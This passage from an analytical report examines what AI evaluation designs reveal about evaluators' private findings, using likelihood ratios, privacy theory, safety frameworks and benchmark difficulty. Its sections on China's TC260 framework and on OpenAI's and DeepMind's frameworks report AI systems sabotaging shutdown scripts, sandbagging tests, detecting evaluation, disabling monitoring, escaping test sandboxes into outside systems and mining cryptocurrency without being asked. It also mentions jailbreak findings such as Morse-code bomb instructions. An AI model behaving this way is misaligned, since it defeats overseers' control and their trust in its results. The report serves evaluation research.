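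The same table is therefore compatible with answers of both 62.5% and 25%, and studying the individual rows more carefully won't show the analyst which is right. The analyst has to find out how the choices came to be made together. If the legislature would have passed the law just as readily without the finding, the joint ratio drops to 1 and the analyst is back at the 10% they started with.

Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger than the product of the separate ratios, so a reviewer can't treat that product as a ceiling. *3.2.4 Composition*, part of a longer work on privacy theory, gives the example of publishing both the number of people who voted yes and the number who voted yes leaving out one particular person. With enough voters, either figure alone may reveal almost nothing about that person, but anyone with both can subtract one from the other to learn how that person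 voted. An institute could accidentally reveal what it spent on biology tests in the same way if it published the total cost of its tests in one document and the cost of everything except biology in another.

### Why people count the same evidence twice

The analysts who misread Iraq's aluminium tubes counted the same evidence several times. Laboratory experiments suggest that people often make this mistake, even when the problem is much simpler and nobody is hiding anything.

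Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw A's 12 and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D, which were 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows that A reported 12 can work out from the 10.5 that B reported 9. But someone in the second group who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because all four include A's high estimate.

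The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Participants in the second group had been told how the averages worked and had passed a quiz on it. Enke and Zimmermann also scored each person from 0 (corrects fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it). The median score was 0.68 with overlapping numbers and 0.05 without. Tripling the pay made people spend longer on the problem but hardly changed the score.

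Complexity seems to have caused the trouble. When the researchers cut the problem down to two computers and one average, the median score fell to zero. When they gave people the full problem in both forms, so that the difference was hard to miss, the vast majority answered correctly. The participants could do the arithmetic, but many didn't notice that they needed to.

An intelligence analyst has more training than a Bonn undergraduate but faces a harder problem, because nobody gives the analyst a diagram showing which clues share a source. More information may not help. *Partial review / thoughts / summaries of "Psychology of Intelligence Analysis"*, an online summary of a 1999 book written for CIA analysts, reports that once experienced analysts have the minimum they need for a judgment, further information generally makes them more confident but not more accurate.

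### Innocent causes

An innocent cause is anything that would have produced the same design whether or not the evaluator had the finding. The more often such a cause determines the design, the less the design reveals. In the trained-biologist row of the table, the chances were 45% and 15%, a ratio of 3. If an innocent cause forces the choice half the time, the chances become 72.5% and 57.5%, and the ratio falls to about 1.26. If it forces the choice nine times in ten, the ratio is about 1.03, and the observer learns almost nothing from the design.

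A legal duty to test is the clearest case of a choice that gives little evidence about a finding. An agency following the American executive order of June 2026 on cyber benchmarks would test cyber capabilities whatever it had seen, so the likelihood ratio for that choice is close to 1. Details that the order leaves to the agency, such as which cyber skills to test first, could still be informative.

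Imitation has a similar effect. If an institute copies its domains from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an observer learns only that it reads the literature. Staff expertise also matters, because people write the tests they know how to write. An institute that hired six biologists in its first year will probably plan a lot of biology tests in its third. The analyst can often check staff pages and old job advertisements for this kind of hiring, which makes the plan less revealing because it could explain the focus on biology.

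Funding can increase or reduce the number of tests for a danger. A grant for work on biological risks produces biology tests, and a shortage of money leaves gaps. In simulations by Bova and colleagues, competition between developers reduces investment in new tests, especially those for the most severe dangers. An observer who sees few tests for severe dangers could easily conclude that the evaluator has found nothing to fear, when it has run out of money to build them.

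Public incidents give everyone a reason to test for the same failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public reports of failures by AI agents and lets evaluation designers match their test cases to recorded incidents, including by what triggered the failure. If a new test closely matches a public incident, the report is enough to explain why someone chose that test. A test that matches no public incident is better evidence of a finding, although someone may simply have thought of it.

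Precaution is probably the hardest cause to rule out. An evaluator may test for a capability it considers very unlikely because the harm would be enormous. It also has good reason to distrust a lack of findings. The Singapore document says that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and mentions that researchers discovered only after one system's release that it consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. A cautious institute will test for many capabilities it has never seen, so its plan will look much like an alarmed institute's plan.

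Any of these causes could itself result from a finding. A legislature may have passed its law after a secret briefing, and a ministry may have paid for six biologists because of what happened in a test. The observer should therefore ask how much more likely the law or the hiring was in a country that had the finding than in one that didn't. An innocent explanation lowers the ratio only to the extent that it would have applied without the finding.

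### What privacy research adds, and where it stops

Statisticians who publish figures from private records face a similar problem, and they keep a precise count of how much they have revealed by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 2, 3 and 2.5 are about 0.69, 1.10 and 0.92, which add up to 2.71, the logarithm of 15. If the design choices are independent, each one therefore adds a certain amount to what the observer has learned.

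Differential privacy limits these amounts. A method of publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record can't change the probability of any published output by more than a factor of e^ε, so ε caps the log likelihood ratio that an attacker can get about that record from one release. *Composition Basics* (Steinke, 2022) gives a short proof that these caps add over several releases if the releases use independent random noise, because their probabilities multiply and so do the likelihood ratios. Three releases with caps of 0.69, 1.10 and 0.92 have a combined cap of 2.71, and an attacker who holds all three can get a ratio of at most 15. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) worked out exactly how far privacy can degrade when the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

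The simple sum is often too high for a long series. The total reaches it only if every release points the same way, which becomes very rare with random noise. Steinke gives a tighter bound that allows a small margin for rare events. For 100 releases capped at 0.1 each, the simple sum is 10, while the tighter bound is about 5.8 with a margin of one in a million. Someone who collects many weak clues about a test plan should likewise expect some to point the wrong way, and should be suspicious if none do.

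The field grew partly out of a discouraging result in Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). The result concerns a database that holds a 0 or a 1 for each person and answers questions about the total for any group. Suppose there are three people, and the first and second have a total of 1, the second and third have 2, and the first and third have 1. No question was about an individual, yet the answers show that the first person has a 0 and the other two each have a 1. Dinur and Nissim proved that the same kind of reconstruction works on large databases even when the answers contain small errors. According to Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, the operator must either limit the number of questions to well below the size of the database or add so much noise that the answers become almost useless.

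Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for evaluation designs, so it doesn't prove that enough pieces of a test plan will reveal the scores. The attacker in the theorem gets many fairly accurate answers to questions about the secret itself. An observer of a test plan gets perhaps a dozen choices and usually can't ask for more, and those choices reflect the secret only through the evaluator's reasons for making them. The database also stays fixed while the attacker works, whereas an institute's findings change with every new system it tests.

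Differential privacy also requires the statistician to add noise from a known distribution, which guarantees a limit on the likelihood ratios. Because the noise in each release is independent, the limits add up across releases even if the people in the database are closely related. Evaluators don't normally choose their domains at random. Nobody knows how likely an institute with a given finding is to write three groups of biology tasks, the choices often share causes, and a single careless choice could have an enormous likelihood ratio. An evaluator could still keep a running total of the information it has released, but the total would be an estimate with no guarantee.

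## What do the threat model and the choice of domains reveal?

A threat model usually reveals more than a list of domains because it involves more choices. But in the published documents, most of those choices are based on evidence that was already public, and some aren't based on any observation.

### The parts of a threat model

The institute with the twelve-page test plan had to decide who might cause harm and how, at which step an AI system would help, and what the target would be. Each decision could reflect a finding, but could also have been made for unrelated reasons.

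The actor in the institute's biology tasks is a trained biologist. The institute may have moved on to experts after finding that the system already helps beginners very well, or it may have found that beginners get nowhere with the system and only a trained person can use its answers. These findings are nearly opposite, so an analyst can't judge from the actor alone whether to be alarmed. The choice may also not reflect any finding, since trained biologists are easier to recruit through a university and safer to have in a laboratory.

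The route to harm in a threat model can reflect intelligence reports as well as test results. If an evaluation plan concentrates on criminals who order materials through a front company, the police may have caught somebody doing that, or the idea may have come from a history of terrorism. Evaluators also prefer routes they can imitate safely, which favours tasks such as breaking into a practice computer.

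The step at which AI would help is probably the most revealing part of a threat model, because an evaluator has little reason to keep testing steps that systems have mastered. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of harmful help, including how to obtain a material, how to turn it into a weapon, how to deliver it and when to strike. If a plan tested only delivery and timing, the reason might be that systems are already good at the earlier steps, or that the plan's authors think people can manage those steps without AI. The CSIS guide advises evaluators to look for the bottleneck, and specialists had opinions about where the bottlenecks were long before language models existed.

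The choice of target tends to reveal a different kind of secret, one about the target rather than about any AI system. A task set in the control room of one type of water plant suggests that the state considers those plants easy to attack. But the evaluators may have chosen that type for a practical reason, for example because one operator was willing to lend them a copy of its software.

### Broad labels and narrow scenarios

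An analyst learns very little from a broad domain label but can learn much more from a specific scenario. Suppose 90% of institutes with an alarming biology finding test biology, and so do 80% of institutes without one (all percentages here are invented). The likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Now suppose 5% of institutes with the finding, and only 0.5% of the others, would write a plan about a trained biologist who works alone and gets stuck when a procedure fails for the second time. The likelihood ratio for a plan with that scenario is 10.

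The scenario is informative because the finding makes it ten times as likely, not because it is rare. Any scenario is rare if its author describes it in enough detail. Task writers have to invent details to make a task realistic, such as whether the fictional biologist works in a garage or a university basement. If they chose a detail arbitrarily, it is equally improbable with and without the finding, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

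Before drawing strong conclusions from a narrow scenario, an analyst can check whether the detail took a lot of work to produce, since evaluators seldom spend months of laboratory time without good reason. The analyst can also check whether the author might have copied the scenario from a public report. China's national framework for AI risks is a good place to try this second check.

### China's framework and its three warnings

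TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) catalogues AI risks and countermeasures. TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It released the framework on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. The framework is guidance, not law, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. He picked out three of the dangers it lists: AI that improves itself, models that deceive evaluators, and models that break out of test environments.

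The first appears in the preface, where TC260 writes, without giving an example, that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems improve themselves at a growing pace. It adds that people should watch whether this outpaces human foresight and control.

TC260 gives examples of the other two. In its section on model safety, it warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide its real abilities. A box describes three cases. Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of their isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside.

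TC260 attributes these narrow scenarios to "industry reports", and close matches for all three were public. A foreign analyst therefore can't infer from how specific they are alone that Chinese evaluators have privately watched Chinese systems do all this. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group, reported that several models had deliberately done badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. The third case closely resembles an incident from July 2026. Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* recounts that OpenAI confirmed models in an internal evaluation had found a loophole and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to get the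 answers to their tests.

Some of the public evidence also concerned Chinese systems. In June, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that outside researchers had found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated. In August, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to researchers quoted in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

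Chinese researchers had also discussed such risks openly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a set of tests from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covered strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication seven months before TC260's release. At least one large developer, Alibaba, had described a breakout by its own agent. Its researchers reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had, without being asked, opened a connection to an outside computer and used their processors to mine cryptocurrency.

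### Where the warnings came from

Earlier versions of the framework show how the list developed. The first version is dated 9 September 2024 in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a copy of the English text from the European standards project SESEC. It already mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control as an extreme scenario, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes. The second version, of September 2025, warned that AI might one day try to break free of human control, according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, add that it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

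So loss of control was on the list before most of these incidents happened, and the third version made it specific. Replacing a broad label with a narrow scenario would normally be a strong clue that the authors had seen something that prompted the change. In this case they had, but the incidents had also been reported in the news.

Before this change in emphasis, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, gave one explanation for the change in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about the release. He said that since the end of 2025 AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that agents' online actions can now have physical effects.

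Political direction is another likely cause. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, quotes a speech from earlier that year in which Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". He asked for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 lists the same four measures in the same order. If the committee was following the speech, it would have written that passage regardless of what its members had seen in a laboratory.

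Other items in the catalogue plainly come from politics and can be explained without a secret test result. TC260 lists foreign export controls, which can cut off the supply of chips, among the safety risks inherent in AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, calls this the most noteworthy provision.

Private findings could still have reached the drafters. OhmyNews counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies that took part, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of the previous version. Six weeks after the release, Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) carried an article by Hu Naying, an official at the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. She wrote that in the academy's replication tests, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular conditions. Her article doesn't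 date the tests, so the academy may have had results while TC260 was drafting, or it may have started testing afterwards.

An outsider reading the framework in September could not have told which, because TC260 had good public reasons to include all three warnings whether or not Chinese evaluators had seen the same behaviour themselves. The warnings are therefore almost no evidence of a private finding, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The secrecy may not be very strict either. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions earlier guidance in which a Chinese technical committee publicly and realistically assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models.

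### OpenAI changes its list

Developers' frameworks allow a closer comparison, because developers also publish test results for their own systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it will do when a system develops them. The first version, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a combined category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

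The version of 15 April 2025 tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion and put five other areas on a second list for further research: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological threats, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

OpenAI explained the change with general criteria. It would track a capability only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It would handle persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for how models should behave.

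The two new entries, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, fit behaviour observed four months earlier. Apollo Research's tests of December 2024 included OpenAI's o1, which sometimes tried to disable a monitoring mechanism and sometimes underperformed on purpose. A reader could have correctly guessed from the entries that OpenAI had seen such behaviour in its own system, but OpenAI had already described Apollo's work in the report that accompanied o1.

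OpenAI's most alarming result of the period barely affected its list of categories. In February 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Seven weeks later, it moved nuclear threats to the research list and kept biology, a category since 2023, on the main one. An observer who looked only at the category names might have noticed this change, but it was only a faint hint of what OpenAI had already stated openly. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached its High threshold for biology.

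Domain labels are generally weak evidence of whether an evaluator has found a dangerous capability, because an evaluator who expects a danger lists it early and the list doesn't change when the danger is found. Any trace of the finding in the design is more likely to be in the tasks than in the domain labels.

### Google DeepMind goes the other way

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serves a similar purpose. Version 2.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) published on 4 February, already covered deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' aims. The 22 September version added harmful manipulation, the use of AI to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

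DeepMind said the new manipulation category built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. It had been publishing such work since at least 2024, so a long-running research programme is enough to explain the addition. In November, it reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached the new manipulation threshold. Adding the category therefore did not mean that DeepMind had built a dangerously manipulative system, at least judging by the next system it described publicly.

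OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months before DeepMind added manipulation. The two categories overlap a good deal, though they aren't identical, and both companies could read the same public research. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the companies had different ideas of what their frameworks were for. OpenAI wanted to keep its framework for harms that met its criteria and deal with persuasion by other means. Neither company published anything to suggest that they had opposite findings, so adding or dropping a category doesn't necessarily show that a company was alarmed or reassured by its results.

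In the same update, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews from external launches to large internal deployments of systems with advanced machine-learning research abilities. Its threat model now included harm that could begin before any customer had access. The company's stated reason was that such deployments can also pose risk, which anyone could infer from what these systems do. The change might also reflect something DeepMind had observed internally.

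Google DeepMind made further changes in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The contents page puts machine-learning research and misalignment (systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) in one section. It also lists a new "tracked" level, below the critical ones, for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a system's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. According to a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, tracked levels prompt a response once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

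In the published result that best fits this change, Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind tested several leading models for these two abilities in 2025 and found no concerning levels of either. The company may have seen something different in newer models before it wrote version 3.1, or it may just have had a working test and wanted somewhere to use it. The new level fits both explanations, so an observer would need to know more about the newer models to choose between them.

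### South Korea's benchmark

*ROK-FORTRESS*, from May 2026, comes closer to listing the threats that a government itself fears. Scale AI, an American company, wrote it with the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body. It contains 1,235 tasks in which someone tries to get harmful information out of a language model, and many of them involve Korean people, places and institutions.

| Domain | Tasks | Share tied to a particular country |
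|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats | 389 | 45% |
| Criminal and financial activity | 382 | 51% |
| Political violence and terrorism | 370 | 65% |
| Information leakage | 94 | 64% |

The totals in the table, which are highest for weapons of mass destruction, depend a lot on what Americans had decided to test, so they don't rank South Korea's worries. Lee and colleagues adapted 739 of the tasks, or 60%, from FORTRESS, an earlier American benchmark. In one task, they replaced Groom Lake, a US military site, with a Korean test site. The last column is no better as a guide to South Korea's worries, because a threat against a politician has to name one, whereas a chemistry question is the same in Seoul and Washington.

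The information-leakage domain is the smallest, but it is more revealing. Its tasks ask for sensitive military or infrastructure details as if the user were looking them up in an encyclopedia. Lee and colleagues were concerned that a model might refuse to explain how to do something dangerous but readily reveal a secret location. Their list of sensitive material includes information that someone could combine with public data to infer classified capabilities, so the benchmark treats this "mosaic effect" as a harm that a language model could cause. Korean policy experts also set the severity scores, and the coordinates of a secret facility fall in the top tier.

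An observer can fairly conclude from this that South Korea worries about AI systems helping outsiders piece together its military secrets, which is unsurprising given that it borders North Korea. But the benchmark doesn't show that any model has leaked such a secret.

The models generally gave less harmful answers to the Korean versions of the tasks, which Lee and colleagues had not expected. Their design was based on the hypothesis that Korean settings would get past safety training designed around Western examples and so draw out more harmful answers. In some models, though, a Korean setting partly cancelled the effect of the Korean language, and for open-source models the language effect reversed when the researchers removed the tricks from the prompts and asked directly. An analyst who saw only the tasks might have mistaken the hypothesis for a weakness the institute had already found.

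### How often a change followed an observation

Nine changes in the three frameworks are clear enough to count. TC260 gave new prominence to refusing shutdown, deceiving evaluators, breaking out of tests and recursive self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion and added sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards. DeepMind added manipulation, and later stealth and situational awareness.

Five of the nine choices, TC260's first three and OpenAI's two additions, followed published observations of AI systems behaving in the way concerned. DeepMind's stealth category followed a reassuring result and looks like a precaution, while its manipulation category grew out of a research programme. OpenAI removed persuasion because of its new criteria. TC260's warning about self-improvement could be a precaution, or it could imitate OpenAI, which had been tracking the same danger for more than a year.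 All nine choices can be explained without a secret finding, although a secret finding could have prompted any of them.

The five are also not independent. The Apollo tests alone probably contributed to three of them, on two continents, which makes the link between observations and domains look more regular than it is. Another reader might split or merge some categories and get a different count.

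Organisations wrote all these frameworks for publication, knowing their rivals would read them. A test plan that one government sends privately to another might reflect the sender's secret findings much more closely. Nobody has published enough of those plans, with the findings behind them, for anyone to check this.

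## What does the difficulty of the tasks reveal?

The difficulty of a test's tasks shows roughly how capable its evaluators expected AI systems to be. It is a better clue than a domain label, because a test that is much too easy or much too hard wastes money. But evaluators often make tests harder than current systems can manage, and an observer who doesn't know how much harder can't infer the finding precisely.

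### How designers match tasks to ability

People who design exams have studied this matching since the 1950s under the name item response theory. The theory puts test takers and tasks on the same scale, so that a test taker has an ability, θ, and a task has a difficulty, b. In the two-parameter model, the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of passing a task is 50% when ability equals the task's difficulty, and it rises as ability increases. The parameter a, the task's discrimination, controls how steeply the chance rises. If a is high, nearly everyone whose ability is below the task's difficulty fails, and nearly everyone whose ability is above it passes.

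An evaluator learns most from an attempt whose outcome is hard to predict. Statisticians measure what an attempt is worth by its information:

information = a²P(1 − P)

As Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, point out, this reaches its peak of a²/4 when difficulty equals ability. With a = 1.5, the figures are:

| Difficulty compared with ability | Chance of success | Information from one attempt |
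|---|---|---|
| Two units easier | 95% | 0.10 |
| One unit easier | 82% | 0.34 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.56 |
| One unit harder | 18% | 0.34 |
| Two units harder | 5% | 0.10 |

Information adds up over tasks, so 20 well-matched tasks give an evaluator about as much information as 110 tasks that are two units too easy. An institute that pays experts to write and check every task therefore has a strong reason to get the difficulty about right, but much less reason to perfect it, because a task that is one unit off still gives 60% of the maximum information.

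The theory also works on language models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 models on eight public safety benchmarks. Nearly every model passed the easy questions and failed the hard ones, so those questions barely distinguished the models. The researchers could recover a model's score on several of the benchmarks from about ten questions chosen to suit its estimated ability. These benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, not dangerous skills, but the same arithmetic applies to any pass-or-fail test.

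### Reading the choice backwards

If evaluators choose tasks near the ability they expect, an observer can estimate that expected ability from the tasks' difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) illustrates how closely the choice can follow the expectation. The researchers picked the most informative half of the questions in a grade-school maths benchmark, first for weak models and then for models two units stronger. The overlap between the two halves (the number of questions in both divided by the number in either) was 0.23, compared with about 0.33 for halves picked at random. Somebody who saw only the chosen questions could therefore have made a good guess at which kind of model they were chosen for.

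The same researchers also used a simpler model, which treats all questions as equally discriminating, on parts of another benchmark where the questions varied less in difficulty. The average overlap was at least 0.92 at every ability level they assumed. An evaluator whose tasks vary little in difficulty will likewise choose nearly the same ones whatever it has found, so its choice reveals little about its findings.

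Adaptive tests, in which a computer picks each question using the answers so far, probably leak the most about results. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the usual rule as picking the question that is most informative at the current estimate of ability. If the questions are equally discriminating, this generally means a harder one after a pass and an easier one after a failure. Anyone who sees the questions in order can therefore infer most of the passes and failures, and so the result, even if the evaluator deletes the scores. Evaluators have good reason to use such tests, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut the cost of several benchmarks by 97% to 99%.

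A fixed test plan reveals less, because an observer can't look up how hard its tasks are. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ability scale has no natural zero or unit. The observer therefore has to run systems of known ability on similar tasks, which is possible only if the plan describes the tasks in enough detail to imitate them.

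Headroom is a bigger problem. Suppose an observer knows a test's difficulty, b, and believes the evaluator added between zero and two units of headroom. The ability the evaluator had in mind could then be anywhere from b − 2 to b. With a = 1.5, a system at the top of that range passes half the tasks and a system at the bottom passes about one in twenty, which an evaluator would regard as very different findings. If the evaluator added the same headroom to every task, seeing more tasks improves the observer's estimate of b but still leaves the ability uncertain by two units.

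The evaluator may have matched the tasks' difficulty to a capability threshold rather than to the ability it expected the system to have. If it only needs to know whether a system is above the threshold, the most useful tasks are those at that level, however capable the system is. The observer would then learn where the threshold is, which developers often describe publicly anyway.

Even a perfect reading of the tasks' difficulty would reveal only what the evaluator believed, which may differ from what the system can do. In the testing model of Bova and colleagues, the evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger it has detected, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If tests detect danger at a constant rate of one per level (an invented rate), there is about a 14% chance (e⁻²) that the estimate is at least two levels too low. This error matters to an observer who wants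 to know how dangerous the system is, but not to one who only wants to know what the evaluator found.

### Three public benchmarks

Anyone can check how well difficulty predicts ability on public benchmarks, because their authors publish both the design and the first scores.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from experts in over a hundred subjects, tested each one on several leading models, and rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions, and reviewers kept 2,500. Because the questions were chosen for what the models of the time couldn't do, anyone who knew the filtering rule could have predicted low scores. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". But someone reading the questions could tell only that the models had failed, not whether they had nearly succeeded. If a government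 institute filtered its tasks against a secret system, anyone who saw the tasks and knew the rule could learn that system's limits.

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems to be well beyond existing AI systems. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) quotes Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, who thought the problems would resist AI "for several years at least". The best models solved less than 2% of them when the benchmark came out in late 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% a couple of months later. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, later added a harder set called Tier 4.

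The ARC Prize Foundation used human testers to set the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. Before the release, the foundation wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely.

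| Benchmark | How its authors set the difficulty | Best score at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Filtered out questions that leading models could answer | 13.4% (early 2025) | 37.5% (November 2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Had experts write problems beyond existing models | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Kept games that ordinary people could solve | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

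Google reported the later score on Humanity's Last Exam for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and newer systems have probably exceeded that score. The other two later scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The mathematics score comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The puzzle score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), which also reports a score of 99.9% for the model with memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

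An observer who assumed that each test matched the best systems of its day would have overestimated those systems every time. For the two benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, the two-parameter model gives a rough size for the error. If every question is equally hard and a is 1.5, a score of 13.4% means that the test was 1.2 units too hard for the best system, and a score of 5% means that it was 2 units too hard. An allowance of two units for headroom is therefore quite realistic. (The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't convert in this way, because it measures efficiency. A system that takes ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% for that level.)

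On the same assumptions, the 97.6% score puts Tier 4 about 2.5 units below the best system. Tier 4 went from much too hard to much too easy in fourteen months. An observer therefore needs to know when the tasks were written as well as how hard they are, and an institute that reuses old tasks could easily mislead a rival unintentionally.

Some of the difficulty was also accidental. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A problem with a wrong answer key is impossible to pass, but failing it doesn't measure the ability it was meant to test.

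These three benchmarks aren't representative of all tests. They were designed to last and to attract attention, which favours tasks well beyond the ability of current systems. Someone who tests for dangerous capabilities has to inform a decision about a particular system, often within weeks, and might choose tasks much closer to that system's expected ability.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

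The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes enough about its cyber tests to allow the same comparison. One of them, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network that a system has to attack. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model finished it until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

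An observer who read "20 hours" as AISI's estimate of what systems could do would have been wrong about every system before Mythos Preview. The observer couldn't infer much from the number of steps either. A range with many steps gives informative scores for both weak systems, which can complete a few steps, and strong ones, which can complete most of them, so AISI could sensibly have built it with either in mind.

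AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, had a better-defended network and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

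Suppose a rival had obtained the plan for Zero Energy while AISI was still building it. The defences would have suggested, correctly, that models were already beating undefended networks, as AISI had announced in April. The rival might also have inferred that AISI didn't think models could beat a defended network yet. That inference would have been right about AISI's beliefs but a poor guide to the models that were about to appear, because a design can't reveal a capability that its designers haven't discovered.

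Someone with only the plan would also have misjudged the difficulty of the finished test, because they wouldn't have known about two details of how it was set up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation.

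METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Its main measure is a system's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4, from 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it could say only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because its tasks don't give reliable measurements beyond that.

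One set of tasks has therefore measured systems whose horizons differ by a factor of more than 250. METR wants to show a trend over years, so it needs short tasks for old systems and long ones for new systems. An observer who knew only that the tasks stopped being useful near 16 hours couldn't have told whether the best system's horizon was two hours or already too long for the tasks to measure. Building long tasks and paying experts to attempt them also takes time, so a test can stay in use after systems have outgrown it. The observer therefore has to allow for overestimating ability if the test still has headroom and underestimating it if systems have outgrown the test.

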